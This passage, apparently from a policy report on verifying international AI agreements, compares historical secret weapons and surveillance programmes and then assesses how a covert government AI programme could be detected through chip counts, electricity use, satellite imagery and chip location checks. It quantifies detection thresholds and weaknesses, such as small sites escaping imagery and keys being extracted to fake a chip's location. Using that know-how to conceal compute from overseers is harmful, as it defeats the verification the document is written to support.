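Britain did something similar in peacetime with Chevaline, a programme that upgraded its Polaris missiles with hardened warheads and decoys to get past the Soviet missile defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government approved development in 1973, and the next Labour governments continued it. Labour had renounced a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons in its October 1974 manifesto, so its leaders had reason to hide the upgrade from their own party as well as from the Soviet Union. A few senior ministers handled the programme and gave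 the full cabinet only a vague outline. In public, ministers said they would keep Polaris effective, which was true but gave members of parliament no idea of the scale of the work.

Chevaline's estimated cost rose from £175 million in 1972 to £1 billion. In January 1980 Francis Pym, defence secretary in the new Conservative government, told the House of Commons about the programme and its cost. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, investigated and in 1982 strongly criticised the failure to tell Parliament about such a large project. Ministers had not broken any statute, because Parliament had approved Chevaline's yearly costs under general headings in the defence estimates. The committee could therefore complain only about a breach of Parliament's expectations, after most of the money had been spent.

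Both governments hid the purpose of the spending from the people who voted for it. No insider leak ended either programme, and both secrets came out when a government had more to gain from publicity than from secrecy. Chevaline also shows that an election can expose a secret, because ministers cannot make the next government keep it.

### Secret work inside legitimate institutions

The Soviet Union was among the first states to sign the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for pharmaceuticals and vaccines. Biopreparat did make medicines, which gave it an innocent reason to buy fermenters, hire microbiologists and build secure laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, put its staff at about 30,000.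 Many of them knew only their own task, or believed a cover story that the work was defensive.

Outsiders got their best early clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant belonged to the Defence Ministry rather than Biopreparat, but it was part of the same weapons effort. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but the convention had no inspectorate. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

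The secret lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their Soviet hosts denied that there was an offensive programme and kept some areas closed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The British and American governments had therefore known about it for more than two years before the public or most other parties to the convention did.

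Iraq's programme escaped detection even though inspectors visited the country regularly. Iraq had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising never to acquire nuclear weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, it had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked that the declared material was still there. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the country's main declared nuclear site. IAEA inspectors went there about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place, but they had no routine right to look inside the other buildings.

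Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, and the Security Council then gave inspectors much stronger powers than they had under the safeguards agreement. Iraq still declared almost nothing at first. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the enrichment work, and American satellites photographed Iraqi crews moving large equipment between sites. When inspectors tried to reach a convoy in June, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and inspectors seized thousands of pages of weapons documents in September. Without the war, nobody would have had the legal power to find most of this evidence.

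Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that the IAEA's old inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities because its designers had focused on declared ones. Every weapons programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. A testing institute that examines only the systems on a ministry's yearly list could miss undeclared systems, just as IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

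### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's member states responded to Iraq with the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it accepts further duties on top of its safeguards agreement. The changes most relevant to undeclared facilities are these:

- The state must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research related to the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site.
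- Inspectors can visit places beyond those where the state has declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check that its declarations are complete. If they are already on a nuclear site, they may need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there.
- Inspectors may take environmental samples, such as wipes from walls and equipment. Uranium particles too small to see can reveal enrichment years after the work has stopped.

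These powers let the IAEA compare different records. If a state declares no enrichment but its factories make centrifuge parts, inspectors have a reason to ask where the parts went. The agency also receives tips from national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies that it lacks. Baker explains that inspectors could already investigate a suspect site under the older agreements, but the Additional Protocol made such visits politically easier and far more common.

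More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but doing so remains voluntary. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost much of their access. Baker finds that safeguards agreements combined with Additional Protocols have had no known major failures. That is encouraging, though a failure to detect a secret facility would itself go unnoticed.

### A programme that rested on one lawyer's opinion

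In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain international communications of people in the United States without court orders, along with bulk records of calls and internet traffic. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally required an order from a special court for such surveillance. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote opinions concluding that the president could authorise the programme without one. For more than a year he was the only lawyer in that office with access to the programme, and the NSA's own lawyers could not read his opinion.

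The inspectors general of five agencies reviewed the programme in 2009. They criticised the Justice Department's reliance on a single lawyer, John Yoo, and concluded that the strict limits on access had damaged its legal review. Officials who later examined Yoo's work found serious legal and factual flaws in it. The NSA's own inspector general gained access only in August 2002, ten months after the programme began. Some congressional leaders and the presiding judge of the surveillance court were also briefed, but Senator Rockefeller's letter to the vice president shows that a legislator could do little with the information.

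By March 2004, the Justice Department's new leaders had decided that part of the programme lacked a legal basis, and several prepared to resign until Bush agreed to changes. Officials also began talking to reporters that year. The New York Times held its story for more than a year, partly because the White House warned that publication would harm national security. It published the story on 16 December 2005 and attributed the account to nearly a dozen current and former officials.

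The courts never finally decided whether the programme was illegal. Two federal judges ruled against it, but appeals courts overturned both decisions on other grounds. The programme was exposed after four years, but Congress legalised much of the surveillance in 2007 and 2008, so exposure changed who controlled it more than what was done.

### A formula for leaks

One way to generalise from cases like these is to estimate how often people give secrets away. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, did this in order to test popular conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance L that a secret comes out within t years as

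L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that a particular person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N people do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives φ, the chance that at least one person exposes the secret that year. Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance of getting through t years without an exposure is exp(−tφ), so L, the chance of at least one exposure in that time, is 1 − exp(−tφ).

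Grimes uses p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4 in a million. For 2,000 people, φ is about 0.0081 and L over ten years is about 8%. For 30,000 people, φ is about 0.115 and L over the same period is about 68%. On the same assumptions, a programme could include no more than 1,257 people if its risk were to stay below 5% for ten years.

Since φ in the formula is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed 63%, even if a million people know. A simpler version with no such limit, L = 1 − exp(−pNt), gives 71% instead of 68% for 30,000 people and almost the same answer for 2,000. At these sizes, the result therefore depends little on the choice of formula and heavily on the value of p.

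#### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed:

| Case | People assumed | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

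PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, is separate from the surveillance that Bush authorised in 2001. For each of his three cases, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that. He used the lowest of the three estimates to show that a moon-landing hoax would have failed even if its members were very good at keeping secrets.

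The PRISM figure counts the NSA's entire staff, though far fewer people would have known about the programme. If a tenth of them knew, p would be ten times higher, and the chance of exposure for 2,000 people over ten years would rise from 8% to 54%. With the FBI's leak rate, it would be 98%. Grimes acknowledges much of this uncertainty and describes his figures as conservative approximations. Because the figures are designed to favour the people keeping the secret, they suit an argument against conspiracy theories better than a forecast of how long a real secret will last.

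#### The correction

The original paper also covered secrets whose keepers die or leave over time. For these, Grimes put a changing φ into a formula that works only when φ is constant. The resulting curves rose and then fell, which would mean that the probability that a secret had already come out could fall over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point within hours.

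Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period, written as an integral:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds).

If a programme has 2,000 members for five years and 500 for the next five, one calculates the risk for each period and adds the two. When N is constant, the integral is tφ, so the worked figures above do not change.

Another reader in the same discussion argued that three cases were far too few to support a general value of p, especially when one gave a leak rate more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That reply is a reasonable defence of the claim about moon landings, but it does not help anyone who needs to know whether the risk for 2,000 people is 8% or 98%.

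### The leak model against the five cases

The next table applies Grimes's formula, with his lowest leak rate, to the five programmes. The headcounts are rough. The Manhattan Project appears twice because only people who know the secret count towards N, and most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Wellerstein puts the operations around Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, at a couple of thousand people at most.

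| Programme | People assumed | Years | Calculated chance of exposure by an insider | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak workforce | 125,000 | 3 | 70% | Spies informed Moscow; the government told the public |
| Manhattan Project, Los Alamos only | 2,000 | 3 | 2% | Same |
| Chevaline | 2,000 (a guess) | 7 | 6% | The government announced it |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 15 | 82% | A director defected |
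| Iraq | 7,000 | 10 | 25% | War and inspections exposed it |
| US warrantless surveillance | 3,000 | 4 | 5% | Officials told a newspaper |

The results are plausible for most of the cases, but five outcomes are too few to confirm a set of probabilities. The results also depend heavily on who counts as knowing, as the two Manhattan figures show. For Biopreparat, the calculated chance falls from 82% to 17% if only 3,000 of its 30,000 staff understood that they were working on weapons.

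The surveillance programme fits worst. Its figure of 3,000 includes people cleared after the newspaper story, so fewer had been cleared by then and the calculated chance was below 5%. Estimating p from this case by Grimes's method gives at least fifteen times his figure. A likely reason is that many insiders thought the programme illegal. Los Alamos scientists, by contrast, mostly believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and those who passed secrets to Moscow had political motives.

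Applying a single leak rate, p, to everyone also assumes that differences in vetting and punishment did not affect whether people talked. *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the atomic programme's leaders handed it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army best able to enforce secrecy in wartime. A Soviet scientist who talked risked prison or death, and an Iraqi engineer might have put his family in danger. American officials who spoke to reporters risked their careers and possibly prosecution.

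The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, but in practice colleagues influence one another. The 2004 dispute gave several officials the same reason to doubt the surveillance programme at the same time, and a reporter can use one source's account to persuade others to talk. Loyalty can spread among colleagues too, so a close team might keep a secret longer than the formula predicts.

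Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process of exposure "memoryless", meaning that the chance of exposure next year does not depend on what has happened so far. The five cases do not seem to fit this description, because their risk of exposure rose sharply at certain moments, such as a change of government, a legal dispute or a lost war. Ten years without exposure would therefore not show that a programme will stay hidden in an eleventh year that includes an election.

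Grimes notes that his model leaves out detection from outside. This was the main way Iraq's programme was exposed, and at Sverdlovsk an accident gave foreign governments grounds for suspicion ten years before an insider confirmed them. Leaving it out makes secrets seem safer than they are. Estimating the leak rate, p, only from exposed cases makes them seem less safe, because secrets that never came out would lower the average. Grimes admits this bias but thinks it is outweighed by his overestimates of how many people knew each secret. He may be right about his three cases, but no one can check this against programmes that are still secret.

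The formula also assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about the bomb, Pasechnik told Britain about Biopreparat, and a congressman apparently told a reporter about the $800 million, but the public did not learn any of these secrets at the time. A better model would need a separate leak rate for each observer who might find out.

### What carries over to AI

Governments can hide an AI programme in a budget using almost the same methods, labelling it "data analysis" much as the atomic bomb was labelled "expediting production". A legislator who asked about the programme might receive an accurate breakdown of spending on buildings, electricity and staff that did not reveal what the computers were doing. However, American notification laws now give a few legislators a firmer right to know than their predecessors had in 1944.

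Legitimate cover is even easier to find for AI. Biopreparat needed a pharmaceutical industry to explain its equipment. An interior ministry already has servers, software engineers and contracts with AI companies, and it can run its declared translator and its secret fourth system on the same machines. Iraq similarly used a declared nuclear site for secret work. The Additional Protocol, which followed, required states to declare research, equipment and whole sites in addition to the material that inspectors had been counting. A comparable AI rule would require a ministry to account for its computers and development work as well as its finished systems.

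Negotiators are unlikely to get such a rule at the first attempt. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that has enough legal authority for governments to close its gaps quickly once they want to. The case of Iraq supports this advice but also shows the danger of waiting, because states accepted tougher inspections only after a near miss.

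Of the kinds of evidence that exposed past programmes, physical evidence would be the least useful for finding a secret AI programme. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and they leave traces on walls and clothing. An AI model is a file that staff can copy in hours, move on a disk and delete without leaving such traces. An accident might not expose the programme either. After Sverdlovsk, doctors saw dozens of people dying of a recognisable disease, whereas victims of a failed hacking test might blame criminals or a foreign state. The chips and power needed for large training runs do leave evidence, but a ministry that adapts an existing model needs much less of both.

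Adaptation also reduces the number of people who have to keep the secret. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, forty staff would have about a 0.2% chance of exposing the fourth system in ten years. If ministers, lawyers, suppliers and auditors brought the number who know to 200, the chance would be about 1% at his lowest rate and 38% at his highest. Neither figure is a forecast, but Grimes's broader conclusion that secrets last mainly because few people know them applies strongly to a project of this size. Training a frontier model from scratch would involve many more people, though builders and electricians would not need to know what the computers were for, just as most workers at Oak Ridge did not know about the bomb.

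A small team can still lose its secret to a foreign state, as happened when a well-placed physicist gave Moscow detailed information about the atomic bomb. A single engineer with access to a model could copy the whole system, including whatever the ministry had trained into it. The state that received the copy would have good reason to keep quiet and use it.

AI also shortens the time a secret has to last. Chevaline took about a decade to develop and was meant to serve for years afterwards, so a leak at any point could affect a weapon that Britain still wanted. Newer AI models usually overtake the best ones within a year or two. A government could build a secret system, use it and replace it in less time than any of the five programmes stayed hidden. Exposure after four years, as with the surveillance programme, might lead to an inquiry and a new law, but it would come too late to change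 how officials had used the first system.

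## Finding undeclared AI facilities from chips, power and imagery

Chip records, electricity use and satellite imagery can probably reveal a secret programme that trains a frontier model from scratch, but would probably miss one that adapts or tests an existing model on about a thousand chips. In open research, the threshold for detection is about 10,000 advanced chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW), though a government might still manage to hide a larger site.

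### Two secret programmes compared

Suppose a government secretly trains a new frontier model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, five times the compute at which California's law starts to apply. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second but achieves 40% of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. These inputs are illustrative. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

- the run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶), or about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second;
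- each chip supplies 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second;
- the government therefore needs about 145,000 chips;
- at 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers, the chips draw about 200 MW, as much as some 170,000 households.

Suppose the invented interior ministry runs its fourth system on 1,000 of the same chips, which together draw 1.4 MW. The chips would need about 40 years to complete the large training run, but about four hours for the further training described earlier, at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. After that the ministry could use them for tests.

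The large programme is similar in size to sites that already exist. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page by a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, held the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips in September 2026 and had 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. Its speed is close to the illustrative 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and the same 40% use, the large programme would need half the chips and power, or about 73,000 chips and 100 MW.

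Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects Omaha to run the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by late 2028. At that efficiency, hardware equal to 145,000 H100s would need about 63 MW, less than a third of the first estimate. The same training run will become harder to spot each year, although governments may also want larger runs.

The two programmes also differ in cost. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a large AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. At that rate, the training run would require about $7.7 billion in capital and the fourth system about $53 million. Spread over four years, $53 million is about $13 million a year, which could fit into the small budget item assumed earlier for the ministry's computers and staff.

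### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An observer can estimate total production from these companies' capacity and sales, then subtract the chips that known owners hold. The remainder is a rough upper limit on how many chips hidden data centres could contain.

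Even a small percentage error in this subtraction leaves many chips unaccounted for. If the world stock were 10 million comparable chips, to take an illustrative figure, a 1% error could miss 100,000 of them. That would be over two-thirds of what the large training run needs and a hundred times what the fourth system needs.

The problem is worse with current figures. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a 1% error is now about 202,000 chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total and enough for nearly seven of the large training runs. Many of those chips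 probably sit in ordinary companies that nobody has asked, so the gap is not evidence that anyone is hiding a million chips. Counting alone could rule out even one such run only if the error fell below about 0.7%, and could rule out the fourth system only if it fell below one chip in 20,000.

Smuggling is the best test of whether chip accounting works against people trying to defeat it. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many shipments went undetected. Epoch assumes that journalists and authorities detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a central guess of 25% based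 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Individual cases are uncertain too. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites counted about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 are, and Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached China. In the largest American indictment, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

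Roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An American agency could buy chips from a domestic supplier. Unlike smuggled chips, these would not have to cross a border, and the sale would create no export record. The agency could also rent chips from a cloud company. Even a perfect count of chips and their owners would then show nothing unusual, because the cloud company would still own them.

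### Electricity and cooling

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so an observer can look for the power going in or the heat coming out. Utility records show how much power a customer draws and how steadily. A data centre's demand tends to be high and steady day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

Observers can estimate a site's computation from the energy it used. In the large training run, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second on 1,400 watts, or about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Running 145,000 chips for 100 days takes about 490 gigawatt-hours, or 1.75 × 10¹⁵ joules. Multiplying the two figures gives back 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, an observer who assumed the chips were twice as efficient as they were would get 10²⁷ FLOP. The observer also could not tell from the electricity total whether the chips had trained one model or answered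 millions of customers' questions.

Telling an AI site from other heavy electricity users is also difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A grid operator would still notice a new 200 MW customer, because it has to plan for the load, but it would not notice the fourth system, whose 1.4 MW could pass for part of an office complex or a hospital.

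### Construction and satellite imagery

A large data centre is visible before it can train any AI models. Builders clear land, put up halls and install power equipment over many months, and commercial satellites photograph each stage. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

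Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They count the units, estimate each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and calculate:

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At one Omaha building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This almost exactly matched a figure in the building's permit. Epoch expects 80% of its computing power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

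The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see, even on some big buildings. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

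The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that the main features of a data centre can be identified in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less. Recognising the small fans on air-cooled units usually takes pixels under 30 centimetres. The report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. In the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, it found that company announcements did not always match images of the data centres. Imagery can therefore correct a public claim about a known site, which is easier than finding a site nobody has mentioned.

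Thermal images can show whether a finished building is running. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes flying a thermal drone over a 50 MW unit at the Vineland data centre. The unit had a reported start date of October 2025, but the cooling equipment covering its roof was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet operating. Satellites can also record heat, in less detail. A foreign government would have to get permission to fly a drone over such a site or do it covertly.

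Outsiders can learn a lot about the AI facilities of companies that are not hiding them. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch usually starts from a public lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, after learning that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings. A concealed programme would not be announced, and researchers might not know which county to search.

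### The smallest site these methods can find

Koopmanschap and Barten combine evidence from cooling, power and imagery to estimate how detection changes with a facility's size. They assume that each H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt, slightly less than in the worked example.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Prospect of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | High; hiding it would be difficult but cannot be ruled out |
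| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large chiller plants, unusual on such a small building | Good if nobody hides it; doubtful otherwise |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Very poor |

The line at 10,000 is based largely on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The fourth system would fall within that range. Four buildings are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than public researchers.

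False alarms are another difficulty. The United States has several million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would still give analysts thousands of buildings to check.

The large training run is well above the line at 200 MW and would stay above it even at the efficiency expected for 2028. The fourth system is well below it, but some proposed treaties would regulate sites of the ministry's size or smaller. One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Imagery and power records could not be used to enforce that limit, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on chip records and people.

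### Purchases and specialists

A secret programme also has to buy equipment and hire people. Customs records can show a country importing more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can flag unusually large hardware payments. Manufacturers also notice large orders. Epoch AI quotes a report of a Chinese broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection. Epoch puts that order at about 2,400 chips, so the ministry's order of 1,000 might attract less attention. The main source of error is that procurement records list a buyer and a product, but the eventual user and purpose may be different, and a police ministry buying servers would raise little suspicion.

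Specialists can reveal a secret programme by changing jobs or ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. An observer today could look for AI researchers who leave well-known companies for a government contractor, or who stop publishing together. But people change jobs for many reasons, and AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence than it was in 1942. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment. Such monitoring would work best on a programme that needs scarce experts in training frontier models. It might miss the ministry's forty staff, who could be competent engineers unknown in the field.

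### Ten methods for checking an international agreement

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main proposals by how much cooperation they need. National technical means require little or no access from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need its permission, and hardware-dependent methods need chipmakers to follow agreed rules.

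| Group | Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling, heat | Small or disguised sites |
| | Whistleblowers | Purpose as well as location | Strict secrecy, few insiders |
| | Energy monitoring | Large, steady power use | Cannot easily identify the user's purpose |
| | Customs data | Unexplained chip imports | Misses chips made at home or imported earlier |
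| | Financial intelligence | Large purchases | The real buyer may be unclear |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Chip numbers, logs, signs of tampering | Hidden hardware, false logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make, and of what kind | Undeclared production |
| | AI developer inspections | Code, training records, staff concerns | Work moved to an unregistered organisation |
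| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Where chips are | Tampering; older chips lack the feature |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of chips | Tampering; older chips lack the feature |

Most of these methods have precedents in other fields. For example, the State Department checks what foreign buyers do with American weapons, and nuclear inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers. The hardware methods have the weakest record because nobody has tested them against a determined state. Wasil and colleagues describe their list as a first step compiled from the literature and informal interviews, not a systematic review.

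They argue that several imperfect methods can cover one another's gaps. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. Remote sensing and energy monitoring both depend on the size of the site, so the fourth system would probably escape both. An employee could report it however little power it used, although a smaller programme has fewer employees. Inspectors who visit only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors missed undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991.

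Most of the ten methods look for a large training run or an unauthorised data centre. But a ministry could break a testing rule with an adapted model without building a new data centre or exceeding a training limit. Wasil and colleagues leave to future research the checks on how a state uses a finished model and on whether it carried out required evaluations.

### Why MIRI would track chips before searching for buildings

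*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction and supports international limits on its development.

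Engineers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several data centres, so a search for a single enormous building could miss a run that uses many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think that even sites with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring for this reason. But data takes longer to travel between sites than within one, and each site adds staff and equipment that someone might notice. A distributed run also needs nearly as many chips in total, so a good chip registry would still show that some were missing.

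Chips are also closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate, because many data centres never train AI. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory, before anyone could hide them.

Under the MIRI plan, governments would first declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras or other equipment to make sure they stayed there. Scher and Thiergart say states could start these inspections immediately with existing technology if they agreed to admit inspectors.

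Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is the easier task, but they think the search for hidden sites will decide whether an agreement works. If every new chip goes into a registry, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. That still leaves some 20 million chips, perhaps a million of them unaccounted for. The problem should shrink as old chips fail or become obsolete, but in the first years a state could run a large programme on hardware it never declared.

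A registry would also have to be run by someone the programme's managers could not overrule. MIRI is thinking of countries checking one another, but within one country, a defence ministry might declare its chips to a government office and then classify the entry. Legislators would then see a registry that looked complete but left out those chips.

### Location checks and current law

Chips could also be located by how quickly they reply to messages. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, and using several servers can narrow the area.

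Checking a chip's location this way depends on keeping its key secret. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to give a false location. Better tamper-proofing would make this harder, but protecting the millions of chips already sold would require adding new hardware to them.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software for its chips and that customers could choose whether to install it. Some states will object to making such software compulsory. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls in the United States for tracking features.

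The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing certain chips for export to China and several other countries (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Congress could then vote to block the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

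Both bills are aimed at foreign buyers, so neither would give Congress a list of chips that American agencies hold. Extending the location checks to domestic chips would not be enough, because a check precise to a few hundred kilometres would only show that the fourth system's chips were in the ministry's own country, where the law allows them to be. Congress would also need to know which agency held the chips and compare them with the systems that agency had declared.

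### How long a site might stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how long a covert AI project would last. It did so for *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay AI far more capable than humans until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the work on covert projects as the group's current best guess, notes that team members had different intuitions, and says that further effort could improve the analysis significantly. The model is therefore useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it can't reliably estimate how long a secret site would last.

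The answers vary so much because they depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection and the number of independent methods. If observers have a 20% chance of finding a site each year, its chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance per year, it is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. For a small site where each of the three methods has only a 1% chance per year, it is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. These rates are all assumptions, and the methods would not be fully independent in practice, because one tip about a large site would probably prompt satellite analysts, customs analysts and spies to investigate the same building.

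Observers also have more than the 100 days of training in which to find a large programme, because construction may begin a year or more earlier. But the fourth system could go into an existing server room within weeks, and the ministry might finish using it before anyone reviewed that year's purchases.

### Who receives the evidence

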